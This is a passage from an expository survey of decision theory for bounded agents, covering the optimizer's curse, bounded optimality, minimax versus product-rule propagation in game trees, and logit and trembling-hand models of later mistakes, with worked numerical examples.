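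Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, considers an analyst who folds these estimates back through a decision tree. Chance first puts the decision maker in one of several situations, each of which offers two options with uncertain payoffs. The analyst estimates both payoffs, keeps the higher estimate and averages over the situations. The errors do not cancel out in the average, because taking the maximum biases every situation's value upwards. If the two options are equally good in each situation and the errors are as before, the analyst overvalues the tree by about 0.56, however many situations there are.

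Gelman points out that the choices within each situation need not be bad. The mistake is in the value of the tree, which can still lead to a bad choice if the agent compares the tree with something else. Suppose a safe act is worth exactly 6 and a risky act leads to three options, each truly worth 5.5 but estimated with the same errors. Folding back values the risky act at about 6.35 on average, so the agent will often give up 6 for 5.5. This can happen even if the agent later takes the option the analysis marked as best.

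Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian statistics, which combines each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of the options vary around 0 by as much as the errors do. Half the variation in the estimates is then error, so the agent should halve each estimate. The highest of three raw estimates averages about 1.20, but the option it belongs to is worth only about 0.60 on average, which matches the average of the halved estimate. The adjustment removes the bias only if the agent has a good idea of how much the options vary and how noisy its estimates are. If some estimates are noisier than others, the adjustment can also change which option looks best, because the agent should give the noisier ones less weight.

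### Judging programs instead of acts

An agent's designer can allow for its failures in a different way. Russell and Subramanian proposed judging the agent's whole program by how well it performs, instead of asking whether each act or computation is the best one.

They contrasted this with two weaker standards. A program has calculative rationality if it eventually finds the act that was best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. Metalevel rationality, which Good called type II rationality, requires the best combination of computations and act for each decision. It counts the time those computations take but not the time the agent takes to choose them.

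Russell and Subramanian's own standard is bounded optimality. V(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the expected utility of running program *l* on machine *M*, given a probability for each environment in the set **E**. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that *M* can run has a higher V. V already accounts for the program's delays, wrong answers and failures to act on right ones, so the designer does not have to assume that later choices will be good. The designer maximizes once, over programs, rather than at each of the agent's decision nodes.

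One of their examples has three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce acts worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When it comes, the agent takes the best act it has found so far, or gets nothing if it has found none. The third procedure produces the best act but has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so running it alone has an expected value of 0.21. Running the first procedure and then the second has an expected value of 0.25.

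Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that sorts mail by reading postcodes. Letters arrive at unpredictable times, and the machine has to finish reading each one before the next arrives. Its slower neural networks are more accurate. At the best rate of about six letters a minute, a sequence of networks chosen by their method did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

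The designer still has to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian gave efficient ways to do this for agents as simple as these, under several kinds of deadline. They did not try to identify the best chess program for a particular computer, and they expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve among larger sets of programs. They therefore also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. The designer's search can also go wrong, but the designer can do it in advance, when the agent has no deadline to meet.

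### Whether the Bellman equation fails for bounded agents

King makes a related argument in a forum post, *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*. The Bellman equation is the general form of folding back for a series of decisions. It sets the value of each state equal to the highest expected value of any available action, counting the immediate reward and the value of the next state. A policy that takes the best action in every state is therefore the best policy overall. King argues that this no longer holds when the policy has to be an algorithm with limited computing power. There may then be no usable algorithm that takes the best action in every state, so we can call a whole policy rational, but not an individual action.

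King's example uses SHA-3, a function that scrambles data and is very hard to reverse. An agent sees a 512-bit output and has to guess how many times the letter *e* appears in the original input, written in hexadecimal (base 16). King mistakenly proposes 32 as the natural guess. The expected number is 8, because 512 bits make 128 hexadecimal digits, each with a one in sixteen chance of being an *e*. King generated the input for the output in the post, and it contains ten *e*s. A program could have that answer stored in advance, but no program could store the answers for more than a tiny fraction of the possible outputs. King suspects, without proving it, that always giving the same guess is close to the best any practical program can do.

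A commenter objected that SHA-3 does not pair each output with a single input. Several inputs can have the same output, and some outputs probably have no input of the right length, so the example does not work as King wrote it. The commenter suggested using a function that pairs inputs and outputs one to one but is still hard to reverse, and King accepted that a random function of this kind might work. Every output would then have one correct answer, and the main point still holds. Choosing the best action separately for each output describes an agent that always answers correctly, but no program on a realistic machine could do this.

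The same thing can happen in a much smaller problem. Suppose a safe act is worth 6, and a risky act leads with equal probability to one of two situations. Going left is worth 10 in the first and 0 in the second, and going right is worth 0 in the first and 10 in the second. The agent will have no time to work out which situation it is in, and it can store only one reply. Folding back with a separate maximum in each situation gives the risky act a value of 10, but the best program the agent can run after taking it has an expected value of 5. The agent should take the safe act, because no program it can run does better.

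The Bellman equation assumes that the agent's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. A limit on memory or program size breaks this assumption, because an answer stored for one state takes up space that an answer for another could have used. King is right about agents of this kind, but the title of the post is too strong. If the program is already fixed, the analyst can still fold back its tree by replacing each maximum with the program's actual choice probabilities. Ortega and Braun's model of limited choice also uses probabilities at the agent's own nodes. The full Bellman equation, including the maximum, gives the right value for the metalevel trees of Hay and colleagues, as long as choosing separately at each decision node takes the metalevel no time or memory. If the metalevel's time or memory is limited, King's objection applies to it too.

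### When the perfect assumption does little harm

An analyst can safely assume perfect follow-through when the agent can finish the analysis and act on it without trouble. The firm choosing between a big and a small plant has plenty of time and reliable figures, so forecasting its later choices would add little.

The assumption is also reasonable when choosing computations is easy, such as when returns diminish at a rate the agent knows. In Russell and Subramanian's model, the choice is easy if the agent knows exactly when the deadline will come, because it only has to run the best procedure that will finish in time. If each second of delay instead reduces the result's value by a fixed amount, the agent should run the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss.

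A false assumption of perfect follow-through may not change what the agent does. If the agent overvalues every branch by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. It can also stay the same when the errors differ slightly. Suppose perfect follow-through would make one branch worth 10 and another worth 8. If the agent's mistakes would lower these values by 3 and 2, the branches are really worth 7 and 6, and the first is still better. If mistakes would lower the first by 3 and leave the second unchanged, the second is better. The errors are often unequal like this when the agent compares thinking further with acting at once, because an agent that acts at once has no later choice to get wrong.

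The analyst can bound the loss from assuming perfect follow-through without forecasting each choice in detail. If the utilities and chance probabilities are right, this assumption never undervalues a branch. Suppose that on every branch the agent's later mistakes would reduce its utility by at most *e* on average. The branch that looks best is then worth at least its apparent value minus *e*, and no other branch is worth more than that apparent value, so choosing it loses at most *e* compared with the best branch available. If working out better choice probabilities would itself reduce the agent's utility by more than *e*, the agent may as well use expecti-max, although it should still expect to receive less than the value computed at the root.

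## Valuing a later choice that will be made with more information

A bounded agent's later choices can also be better than folding back predicts, because the agent may know more by the time it makes them. Suppose a player has two moves. The first gives a 0.6 chance of winning, whatever the player does or learns afterwards. The second forces the opponent's reply and then lets the player choose between two positions, each of which independently has a 0.5 chance of being a win. Minimax values the second move at 0.5, the maximum of 0.5 and 0.5, so under minimax the player should make the first move.

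That value is right if the player will know no more at the later choice than it does now. But by then the player may have searched far enough to see whether each position is a win or a loss. It then loses only if both are losses, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second move is therefore worth 0.75 and is clearly the better one. (Seeing the outcome of only one position would help just as much. The player would take that position if it is a win and the other if it is not, for 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.)

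If the player will see both outcomes with probability *r*, and otherwise learns nothing new, the second move is worth

*r* × 0.75 + (1 − *r*) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.25*r*.

This exceeds 0.6 when *r* is above 0.4. The player therefore needs to forecast both how much it will learn before the later choice and how well it will choose.

Always sticking to the earlier analysis would lower a player's chance of winning here. Suppose one of the two positions has a 0.51 chance of being a win instead of 0.5. That position is the best option under today's analysis, and a player that commits to it wins 51 per cent of the time. A player that waits, sees both outcomes and takes a win if there is one succeeds 75.5 per cent of the time. An agent that departs from its earlier plan may therefore have made a mistake or learned something.

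Minimax goes wrong in this example because it takes the maximum of two averages. A player that finds out more before choosing gets the average of the maximum, which is never lower. An analyst who can list what the player might find out can put a chance node before the later decision, as in the tree for checking two chess defences. Expecti-max then gives 0.75. However, a game program usually cannot list the possible results of a search it has not yet run.

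### Allowing for information the player does not yet have

*On Optimal Game Tree Propagation for Imperfect Players* (Baum, 1992) showed that a program can account for this extra information before it is available, using only the fact that the player will be able to search beyond the current search's leaves when play reaches a later position. Baum concluded that minimax misvalues the position at every node.

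Whether minimax's estimate is too low or too high depends on who makes the later choice. If the opponent chooses between the two 0.5 positions and can see both outcomes, the player wins only if both are wins, which has a probability of 0.25, but minimax again gives 0.5. Frank's view that minimax errs on the side of caution therefore holds here only at the player's own nodes. At the opponent's nodes, it is optimistic to assume that leaf estimates will not change.

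The product rule, which Judea Pearl proposed as an alternative to minimax, goes to the other extreme. Let W(*n*) be the probability that the player wins from node *n*. Then:

- at the player's own node, W(*n*) = 1 minus the product over *c* of (1 − W(*c*));
- at the opponent's node, W(*n*) = the product over *c* of W(*c*).

Frank explains that for this rule to be correct, the outcomes at the leaves would have to be independent, and both players would have to learn all of them as soon as the player has made its current move. In the example, this means setting *r* to 1, while minimax sets it to 0. Neither value is realistic for a long game.

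The product rule also gives extreme values when there are many moves. If each of 30 moves has an independent 0.5 chance of being a win for the player, the rule calculates a chance of winning within a billionth of 1 when the player is to move, and equally close to 0 when the opponent is. In several small games, Frank found that the rule's values swung between very high and very low as the search got deeper.

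Baum argued that minimax is approximately correct near the top of the tree and that a rule closer to the product rule is better near the bottom. Suppose a program looks six moves ahead at every turn. When play reaches a node two moves down, the new search will extend only two moves past the old leaves, so the program will have learned little about them. At a node just above the leaves, the new search will extend five moves past them. In the example's terms, *r* rises from near 0 at the top of the tree towards 1 at the bottom. Baum proposed a simple model of how deeper search adds information and derived a formula that is correct at every level of the tree under that model. He extended the formula to games with draws and to leaves whose outcomes are correlated.

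### Best play for imperfect players

Baum and Smith (1997), in *A Bayesian-Approach to Relevance in Game Playing*, developed the idea into a full method for game programs. Frank, in *Rational partial state-graph search*, describes an earlier draft of it, in which they call their way of valuing positions "best play for imperfect players". The program takes a maximum only at the root, where it has to choose now, with today's estimates. It treats every later choice, by either player, as a chance event. In Frank's formal version, the value of a later node is

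V(*n*) = the sum over *c* of P(the player to move at *n* chooses *c*) × V(*c*).

These are choice probabilities in the same sense as before, but V(*c*) must be the value of *c* in the cases where the player chooses it, rather than its value today. In the example, the player is equally likely to choose either position. If it sees both outcomes first, and tosses a coin when they are the same, the position it chooses will be a win three times in four. V(*c*) is then 0.75 for each position, and so is the weighted average. Using today's values would give ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5, which leaves out the 0.25 gained by seeing the outcomes before choosing.

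When the agent's choice will depend on new information about the options, the analyst has to forecast how often the agent will pick each option and also know how good that option tends to be when the agent picks it. In the small tree with a risky act, the forecast was enough because the later options were worth exactly 10 and 0 whatever the agent learned.

Frank defines a position's value in a way that meets this requirement, as the probability that the player wins from it, given that play between these particular players arrives there. Under this definition, a programmer gathering statistics for leaf estimates should count the results of real games that reached a certain kind of position. Setting up positions of that kind at random and having the same players finish the games may give a different figure, because players steer towards some positions and away from others.

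His definition also differs from the probability that a position is a win with perfect play. Frank credits Baum and Smith with pointing out that a position may be a win in theory but too difficult for a real player to win. A program choosing its next move needs an estimate of how often it would itself win from the resulting position.

### Folding back distributions

To forecast a later choice, a program must account for how its estimates may change before then. Baum and Smith therefore replaced the single number at each leaf with a probability distribution over future estimates. Frank defines a future estimate as the expected utility that a player would assign to the position after a typical amount of further search below it. The current estimate is the mean of this distribution.

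A distribution over future estimates is usually narrower than one over final outcomes. A position with a 0.5 chance of being a win will turn out to be either a win or a loss, but a few more seconds of search may move the estimate only to 0.6 or 0.4. Only this smaller change in the estimate can affect the player's next choice.

Let F_*c*(*x*) be the probability that the future estimate of position *c* is at most *x*. If the player will take the option with the highest estimate, the value it gets is at most *x* only when every option's estimate is at most *x*. If the estimates are independent, then

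F_*n*(*x*) = the product over *c* of F_*c*(*x*).

At an opponent's node, the program multiplies the probabilities that each estimate is at least *x*, because the opponent will take the lowest.

Suppose that further search will move the estimate of each 0.5 position to 0.8 or 0.2, independently and with equal probability. There is a ¼ chance that both estimates will fall to 0.2. Otherwise, the player can choose a position with an estimate of 0.8, so the best option averages 0.65, which beats the safe 0.6. More generally, if search will move each estimate up or down by *d*, the later choice is worth 0.5 + *d*/2, so the player should make the second move when *d* exceeds 0.2.

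The table gives the value of the choice between the two positions under different forecasts. It includes average propagation, which averages the minimax and product values at each node.

| Forecast or rule | Value if the player chooses | Value if the opponent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (minimax) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average propagation | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Each estimate will become 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
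| Both outcomes known (product rule) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A program can do these calculations quickly. Baum and Smith represent each distribution as a short list of possible values with their probabilities, so its cumulative distribution is a staircase. The program can merge the lists for several options exactly, without working out the choice probabilities separately. At the root, it plays the move with the highest average.

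The method also relies on an approximation that Baum and Smith call "depth-free", which assumes that a little further search changes an estimate about as much as a lot, so it matters mainly whether there is any further search. This simplifies the calculation but drops the distinction in Baum's 1992 analysis between choices near the top of the tree, where the player will have learned little, and choices near the bottom.

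For games like chess, Baum and Smith proposed learning the distributions from past play. The programmer sorts positions into classes and uses a library of well-played games to fit a formula for the average result in each class. An ordinary program then plays many games, and the programmer records how much its estimates change when it searches deeper, for example to six moves.

The recorded changes are useful only if the deeper estimates are reliable. For example, the player must win from about eight in ten of the positions that the deeper search rates at 0.8. If the deeper search just makes different errors from the shallower one, averaging the highest estimate will overvalue the later choice, as in the optimizer's curse.

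The players in this model are imperfect because they cannot search the whole game, but each still chooses the move that looks best to it on its turn. The calculation does not cover a player that identifies the best move but plays a different one.

### How independent the positions are

Multiplying the distributions is correct only if the future estimates are independent. In the example, if the two 0.5 positions always have the same outcome, seeing both does not help the player, and the later choice is worth 0.5. If exactly one of them is always a win, the choice is worth 1. Frank shows that, for a player who will know the outcomes, the value is at least the highest of the options' win probabilities and at most their sum, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1.

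Positions one move apart in a real game often have related values because most of the board is the same. Frank measured this relation in two small games as the fraction of a player's uncertainty about a position's true result that would disappear if the player learned the result of a neighbouring position, one that a different move would have reached. The score runs from 0, when the neighbour's result removes none of the uncertainty, to 1, when it removes all of it.

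In tic-tac-toe, the score was 0.12 when positions were weighted by how often random play reaches them. A tree of the same shape with random results at its ends scored 0.07. Much of the apparent dependence therefore came from the way Frank counted. In Dodgem, where each player tries to move two pieces across a 3 × 3 board, the score was 0.10. It rose to about 0.27 when Frank gave equal weight to each position that can follow from another. He considered the results inconclusive, partly because positions can be independent in pairs but strongly related in larger groups.

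Baum and Smith expected dependence to matter little, but they gave their program a setting to compensate for it. Frank reports that in early trials the best setting compensated heavily. By 1997, Baum and Smith had found that their independence approximations were "significantly violated" in the games they tested. When both sides searched the same tree, their method still played significantly better in those games than minimax, which ignores later information, or the product rule, which assumes that the players will learn everything.

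Many modern programs evaluate a position with roll-outs, in which they play the game to its end with random moves. They pass the results up the tree but not between neighbouring positions. *Coherent Inference on Optimal Play in Game Trees* (2010) instead relates neighbouring positions through a probabilistic model of the tree, which it uses to infer each position's value under optimal play. This is not the value Frank defines, because a bounded player may be unable to play optimally from that position.

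### When deeper search leads to worse moves

Pathology occurs when searching more deeply makes a minimax program choose worse moves, as in Nau's model with independent errors. In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Nau (1983) studied pathology in two invented games and tested whether the product rule would avoid it.

In the first, the P-game, each square of a board contains 1 or −1 at random. The players take turns dividing the board into equal strips and discarding all but one, until a single square remains and decides the winner. Neighbouring positions are independent. The second, the N-game, has the same moves, but neighbouring positions tend to be similarly strong because Nau gave each branch of the game tree a value of 1 or −1 at random and added up the values along the path to each square. The sign of the total decides who wins there. In both games,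 a leaf estimate is the share of the remaining squares that favour the player.

The table shows how often each rule found the winning move with ten moves left in the game, when one of the two available moves won and the other lost. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Search depth | P-game, minimax | P-game, product rule | N-game, minimax | N-game, product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 67.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
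| 3 | 66.3% | 67.3% | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 74.7% | 98.8% | 99.2% |

In the P-game, minimax got worse with depth while the product rule improved. In the N-game, both improved, with little difference between them. Nau also proved that pathology must occur under certain conditions if each position offers enough moves. One condition is that the estimate at one position depends only to a limited extent on the estimates at others on the same level. Under these conditions, as the search deepens, minimax becomes more and more likely to give every available move the highest possible value, leaving the program to pick one at random.

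Pearl found that, in a certain class of games, search avoids pathology only if the error in the leaf estimates falls by more than half with each extra level. When he changed the trees so that some lines of play ended early, the pathology disappeared. Chess has such early endings, and they may be another reason its programs avoid pathology, besides the related values of neighbouring positions.

Kaindl, Horacek and Scheucher (2017) describe another explanation in *Product Propagation*, taken from earlier work by two of them. A chess program's leaf estimates have many possible values, and large ones are more reliable than small ones. A deeper search reaches more positions in which one side is clearly ahead, so its leaf estimates are more accurate on average, even though the program calculates them with the same formula.

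Real games can still show some pathology. Dodgem has only 1,963 positions, so Frank could calculate the correct moves for all of them. Minimax chose a correct move several per cent less often when it searched six moves ahead than five. The product rule's results fluctuated more but improved at roughly the same rate overall. The game was an undemanding test because the leaf estimates came from its true results. A program that used these estimates without further search chose correctly in more than 89 per cent of positions.

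### Contests between the rules

A rule that chooses better moves does not necessarily win many more games. Nau generated 1,600 P-games for each search depth and had minimax and the product rule play each game twice, with each rule moving first once. The product rule won 47.8 to 54.0 per cent of the games at depths of two to eight moves. With a different formula for the leaf estimates, which Pearl thought would be closer to true probabilities, it won 50.1 to 54.9 per cent.

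Nau explained that the margin was small because a player has to exploit an opponent's mistake and then avoid making one itself. At depth six, the product rule was better than minimax at a few points in the game but had little advantage elsewhere. From the two rules' success rates on single moves, Nau calculated that the product rule should win 53.9 per cent of games at that depth, and it actually won 54.0 per cent.

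Later contests counted only the boards on which one program won both games, since the other boards do not show which program played better. Nau and two colleagues found that the product rule beat minimax at most depths in P-games, while minimax did better at depths three and four in games where neighbouring positions were related. Average propagation did at least as well as either rule in these contests, and often several per cent better. In the example with two 0.5 positions, averaging amounts to setting *r* to ½, so its success fits Baum's argument that a player will usually learn something, but not everything, before a later choice.

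Researchers have also compared the rules at Kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. Ping-Chung Chi and Nau found that the product rule beat minimax in a small version of the game when both searched to the same depth. In Baum's experiments, his formula did better at Kalah than either rule. Baum and Smith later tested their method on games including Kalah, Othello and Warri, which is also played with seeds and pits.

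The gains in these results may not come only from allowing for later information, because the product rule also uses more of the leaf estimates than minimax does. Suppose one move lets the opponent choose between positions that the program rates at 0.55 and 0.55, and another lets the opponent choose between 0.45 and 0.9. Minimax compares 0.55 with 0.45 and selects the first move. The product rule compares about 0.30 with about 0.41 and selects the second. Minimax ignores the 0.9, so one badly wrong estimate can decide its choice, while the product rule gives some weight to every leaf.

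Kaindl and colleagues examined this kind of disagreement by generating every possible tree of a certain type, modelled on chess but with only two moves in each position. They looked at the cases where the rules disagreed and only one was right. With a search two moves deep, there were 3,886 such cases. Minimax was wrong in 50.8 per cent of them and the product rule in 49.2 per cent.

At a depth of three, the product rule did better in quiet positions, where estimates changed little from move to move, and when one side was clearly ahead. Minimax did better when the last move could change an estimate sharply. Each rule's largest advantage was about four percentage points.

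### Where minimax still does better

Minimax benefits from accurate leaf estimates. Kaindl and colleagues calculated that, in the two-move search, minimax would overtake the product rule once about 95 per cent of the estimates favoured the right side, if errors were equally likely everywhere. A player with very accurate estimates has less to learn before its later choice. If it rates one option at 0.95 and the other at 0.05, minimax gives the choice a value of 0.95 and the product rule gives only slightly more, 0.9525.

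Minimax also did better in deeper searches when the product rule used estimated probabilities. Kaindl and colleagues simulated 393,213 pairs of games for each search depth, with each rule moving first in one game of the pair. At a depth of two, the product rule won both games in 5,212 pairs and minimax did so in 4,834. Minimax won at a depth of three and at every depth from five upwards, and its lead tended to grow with depth. When they gave the product rule the true probabilities of winning, however, it beat minimax at every depth. The product rule therefore lost partly because its probabilities were estimates, but a real program would not have the true ones.

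Minimax can also search much deeper in the same time, because alpha-beta search skips irrelevant branches. The product rule has no comparable shortcut, because nearly every leaf changes the product. Kaindl and colleagues estimate that skipping branches lets minimax search about a third deeper when it examines moves in random order, and nearly twice as deep when it examines the best moves first. In their simulations, minimax made fewer errors at a depth of eight than the product rule did at a depth of four, even when the product rule had the true probabilities.

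Kaindl and colleagues concluded that chess programs have good reason to use minimax, and that the product rule may be better when a program can search only very shallowly. They did not test Baum and Smith's method, which requires a forecast of how each estimate may change. That method can be competitive without alpha-beta search. Baum and Smith's program, which used its own rule for choosing which positions to search, beat a highly ranked alpha-beta program at Othello, even when its opponent had considerably more time.

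## Valuing a later choice that may be a mistake

Baum and Smith's players always choose the move that looks best to them when their turn comes. Real agents sometimes take an option that looks worse because they are hurried, distracted or careless. An analyst who expects such mistakes can again replace the maximum at a later decision node with an average of the options' values, weighted by the probability that the agent will choose each one. If the agent will learn nothing new before it chooses, the analyst can use today's values. This requires a model of the choice probabilities. The available models differ in whether mistakes that lose more value are rarer, and in whether an unexpected choice is a mistake at all.

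### A fixed error rate

In the simplest model, the agent takes the best option with probability 1 − *e* and a worse one with probability *e*, whatever the stakes. If the options are worth 10 and 8 and *e* is 0.1, the choice is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. If the worse option is worth −20, the choice is worth 7. Errors also build up over a plan, so an agent that must choose correctly five times in a row, with the same error rate each time, succeeds 59 per cent of the time.

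The best-known use of such errors is in game theory. In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1974, published in a journal in 1975), Selten wanted to rule out equilibria that rest on foolish plans for parts of a game that the players never expect to reach. He assumed that at every decision point a player has some small chance of making each available choice by mistake, an idea known as the trembling hand. Play can then reach any part of the game, so a player needs a sensible plan for all of it. Selten let the error probabilities shrink towards zero and kept the equilibria that remained in the limit.

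Selten's trembles are therefore not an estimate of how often people make mistakes. According to *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games*, treating departures from rational play as the trembles of otherwise perfectly rational players is logically consistent but doubtful as a description of real behaviour. A fixed error rate suits slips unrelated to the stakes, such as pressing the wrong key.

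Even a tiny error rate can break a tie between two options. Suppose an agent can take 10 now or move on to a choice between 10 and 0. Expecti-max values both options at 10. But if the agent has any positive probability *e* of choosing the 0 by mistake, moving on is worth only 10(1 − *e*), so it should take the 10 now. Game theorists disagree about whether a player should allow for its own later mistakes. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, a variant of Selten's concept, each player allows for other players' mistakes but not for its own later ones, so it may take either route to the 10. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, find this odd. They question why a player would risk a later mistake, if mistakes are possible at all, when it could secure its preferred payoff at once.

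### Logit choice

People are less likely to make a mistake when it would cost them a lot. In logit choice, the probability of choosing option *c* is

P(*c*) = e^(λV(*c*)) divided by the sum of e^(λV(*d*)) over all the options *d*.

λ is the precision. At a precision of 0 the agent picks at random, and at a very high precision it almost always takes the best option. With options worth 10 and 8 and a precision of 1, the agent takes the better option with probability 0.88, so the choice is worth 9.76 on average. If the worse option is worth 0, the agent takes it about once in 22,000 choices, and the average is almost exactly 10.

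The worse option therefore does most harm when it is slightly worse than the best one. At a precision of 1, mistakes between two options lower the average most when the gap is about 1.28, and even then by only 0.28. Mistakes are more common when the gap is smaller, but each one loses little, and when the gap is larger they are too rare to lower the average as much.

The precision λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities, since multiplying every utility by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. In the small tree, where the safe act is worth 6 and the risky act leads to a later choice between 10 and 0, the risky act is better if λ is above about 0.04.

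*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) applied this rule to whole game trees. Each player chooses probabilistically and assumes that the others do too. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) explains that a player's choice at each later node is treated as that of a separate, error-prone agent. The analyst starts at the last node, where the payoffs are known, and calculates the choice probabilities there. These give the expected payoffs at the node before it, and so on back to the root.

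The possibility of a later mistake makes an earlier one more likely. Suppose an agent first chooses between taking a sure 8 and moving on to a choice between 10 and 8. Moving on is worth 9.76 rather than 10 because the agent may choose the 8 at the second node. The gap between the options at the first node is therefore 1.76, so the agent moves on with probability 0.85, and the whole tree is worth 9.50.

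### Evidence from the centipede game

In the centipede game, two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player can take the larger of two sums of money, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles both sums and gives the other player the same choice. McKelvey and Palfrey ran a four-stage version in 1992. Player 1 could start by taking $0.40 and leaving $0.10 for player 2. If both players passed every time, player 1 received $6.40 and player 2 $1.60.

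Folding back assumes that both players always choose the best option. Player 2 would take at stage 4, so player 1 should take at stage 3, so player 2 should take at stage 2, and so player 1 should end the game at once, but people rarely did.

| Stage and player | Payoff from taking (cents) | Average payoff from passing (cents) | Observed rate of taking | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, player 1 | 40 | 120 | 7% | 16% |
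| 2, player 2 | 80 | 126 | 38% | 27% |
| 3, player 1 | 160 | 220 | 64% | 37% |
| 4, player 2 | 320 | 160 | 75% | 69% |

The average payoffs from passing come from folding back the tree with the observed rates. Since a quarter of the players who reached stage 4 passed there, passing was more profitable at every earlier stage. The 120 at stage 1 also allows for the chance that player 1 will not pass at stage 3. A player 1 who was certain to pass there could expect 144.

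Goeree and colleagues report fitted rates from a model related to logit, in which choice probabilities depend on the ratios of the payoffs. In ordinary logit, the doubling payoffs would make players much more precise towards the end, yet a quarter of them still gave up 160 cents at the last stage. The fitted rates rise from stage to stage, as the observed ones do, but they are far too low at stage 3. This is hard to fix because passing at stage 3 paid more on average. If players care only about average payoffs and forecast them correctly, any rule that makes better options more likely must predict that fewer than half will take. The players may have expected less generosity at stage 4, or disliked the risk of ending up with 80 cents. McKelvey and Palfrey concluded that quantal response could account for behaviour that researchers had previously attributed to altruism.

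A model of mistakes can also fit the data too easily. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2006), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response can match any pattern of behaviour in any normal-form game (a table of strategies and payoffs) unless the analyst adds further assumptions about the errors. Goeree and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent choosing between options worth 1 and 2. The agent always sees the 2 correctly but usually sees the 1 as a 3, so it usually chooses the worse option. Rare large errors in the other direction keep the average error at zero. Goeree and colleagues reply that if the errors on different options are independent and have the same distribution, which is the standard assumption in applied work, the agent must be at least as likely to choose the better option as the worse one.

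### Someone who knows they make mistakes

Using the average in a forecast assumes that the agent knows its own error rates. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, worked out what this assumption implies for behaviour. In Ke's model, a person chooses a menu and then a lottery from it, and may make a mistake at either stage.

Ke's central axiom requires a person to be equally likely to choose a menu and a single lottery that gives the same overall chance of each outcome, once the person's mistakes are counted. An investor, for example, might know how often they invest badly and how much it costs them, but be unable to stop. Another axiom requires the person's underlying preferences, which show in what they choose more often, to obey expected utility theory.

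Ke proved that these axioms, with some more technical ones, hold exactly when the person chooses each option with probability proportional to φ(*u*), where *u* is the option's utility and φ is an increasing function, and the value of a menu is the average utility of its options, weighted by those probabilities. Logit is the case φ(*u*) = e^(λ*u*).

The ratio of φ to its slope measures how error-prone the person is at each level of utility. In logit this ratio is always 1/λ, so a gap of 1 produces the same rate of mistakes whether the options are worth 0 and 1 or 100 and 101. Logit therefore cannot describe Ke's example of someone who picks the better option 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. A function such as φ(*u*) = *u*^*k*, which Goeree and colleagues fitted to the centipede game, makes mistakes more common as all the options improve by the same amount.

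Ke tested logit on two classes of about 50 doctoral students. They first chose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. They then chose between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In expected utility theory, the difference in utility between the two options is the same in both pairs, so logit predicts the same split of choices. In both classes, fewer students chose the option with a chance of $5 million in the second pair than in the first. The majority's preference did not reverse, so the results were consistent with Ke's more general model.

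### When the agent's tastes vary

Dynamic logit, which economists use to model series of choices, has the same choice probabilities as logit mistakes but a different explanation for them. Just before choosing, the agent learns of a change, unseen by the modeller, in how much it likes each option. For example, someone may usually value one restaurant at 10 and another at 8 but prefer the second one tonight, so going there is the right choice.

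If these taste shocks are independent, average zero and follow a particular bell-like curve (the extreme-value distribution), the value of the later choice is the log-sum-exp:

V(*n*) = (1/λ) × the natural logarithm of the sum over *c* of e^(λV(*c*)).

For options worth 10 and 8 at a precision of 1, this value is 10.13, compared with an average of 9.76. It exceeds 10 because the agent takes the second option only when the shocks make it better. The gain comes from learning the shocks before choosing, just as a player gains from seeing the outcomes of two 0.5 positions before choosing between them.

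Adding another option worth 8 moves the two values in opposite directions. If choices vary because of mistakes, the agent has one more way to go wrong, and the average falls from 9.76 to 9.57. If they vary because of taste shocks, the agent has one more option that might turn out better than expected, and the log-sum-exp rises from 10.13 to 10.24. Eight options worth 8 have a log-sum-exp of 10.08, so an agent with varying tastes would prefer them to a single option worth 10. This preference makes sense for eight restaurants whose appeal varies independently, but not for eight copies of the same meal or eight equally bad chess moves.

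A modeller who sees only the final choice cannot tell mistakes from taste shocks, because the agent picks the 10 with probability 0.88 in both cases. Ke points out that an earlier choice can distinguish them. An agent that expects to make mistakes will tend to accept a sure 10 in place of the menu, while one whose tastes vary will tend to keep the menu.

Signorino (2003), in *Structure and Uncertainty in Discrete Choice Models*, distinguishes agents' mistakes and their private knowledge of their own payoffs from the modeller's ignorance. When only the modeller is uncertain, nothing is random for the agent, so it can forecast its later choice exactly and should value that choice at the maximum. Signorino showed that these sources of uncertainty can lead to different statistical models of the same tree, and that using the wrong model biases the results.

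The log-sum-exp also assumes that each shock is independent of earlier ones, but real tastes often last. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) shows that an agent's choices may then seem to depend on its past choices, because those are evidence of its current tastes. A diner who picked the usually less appealing restaurant last night is more likely to pick it tonight, and the forecast should allow for that.

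### When deliberation has a cost

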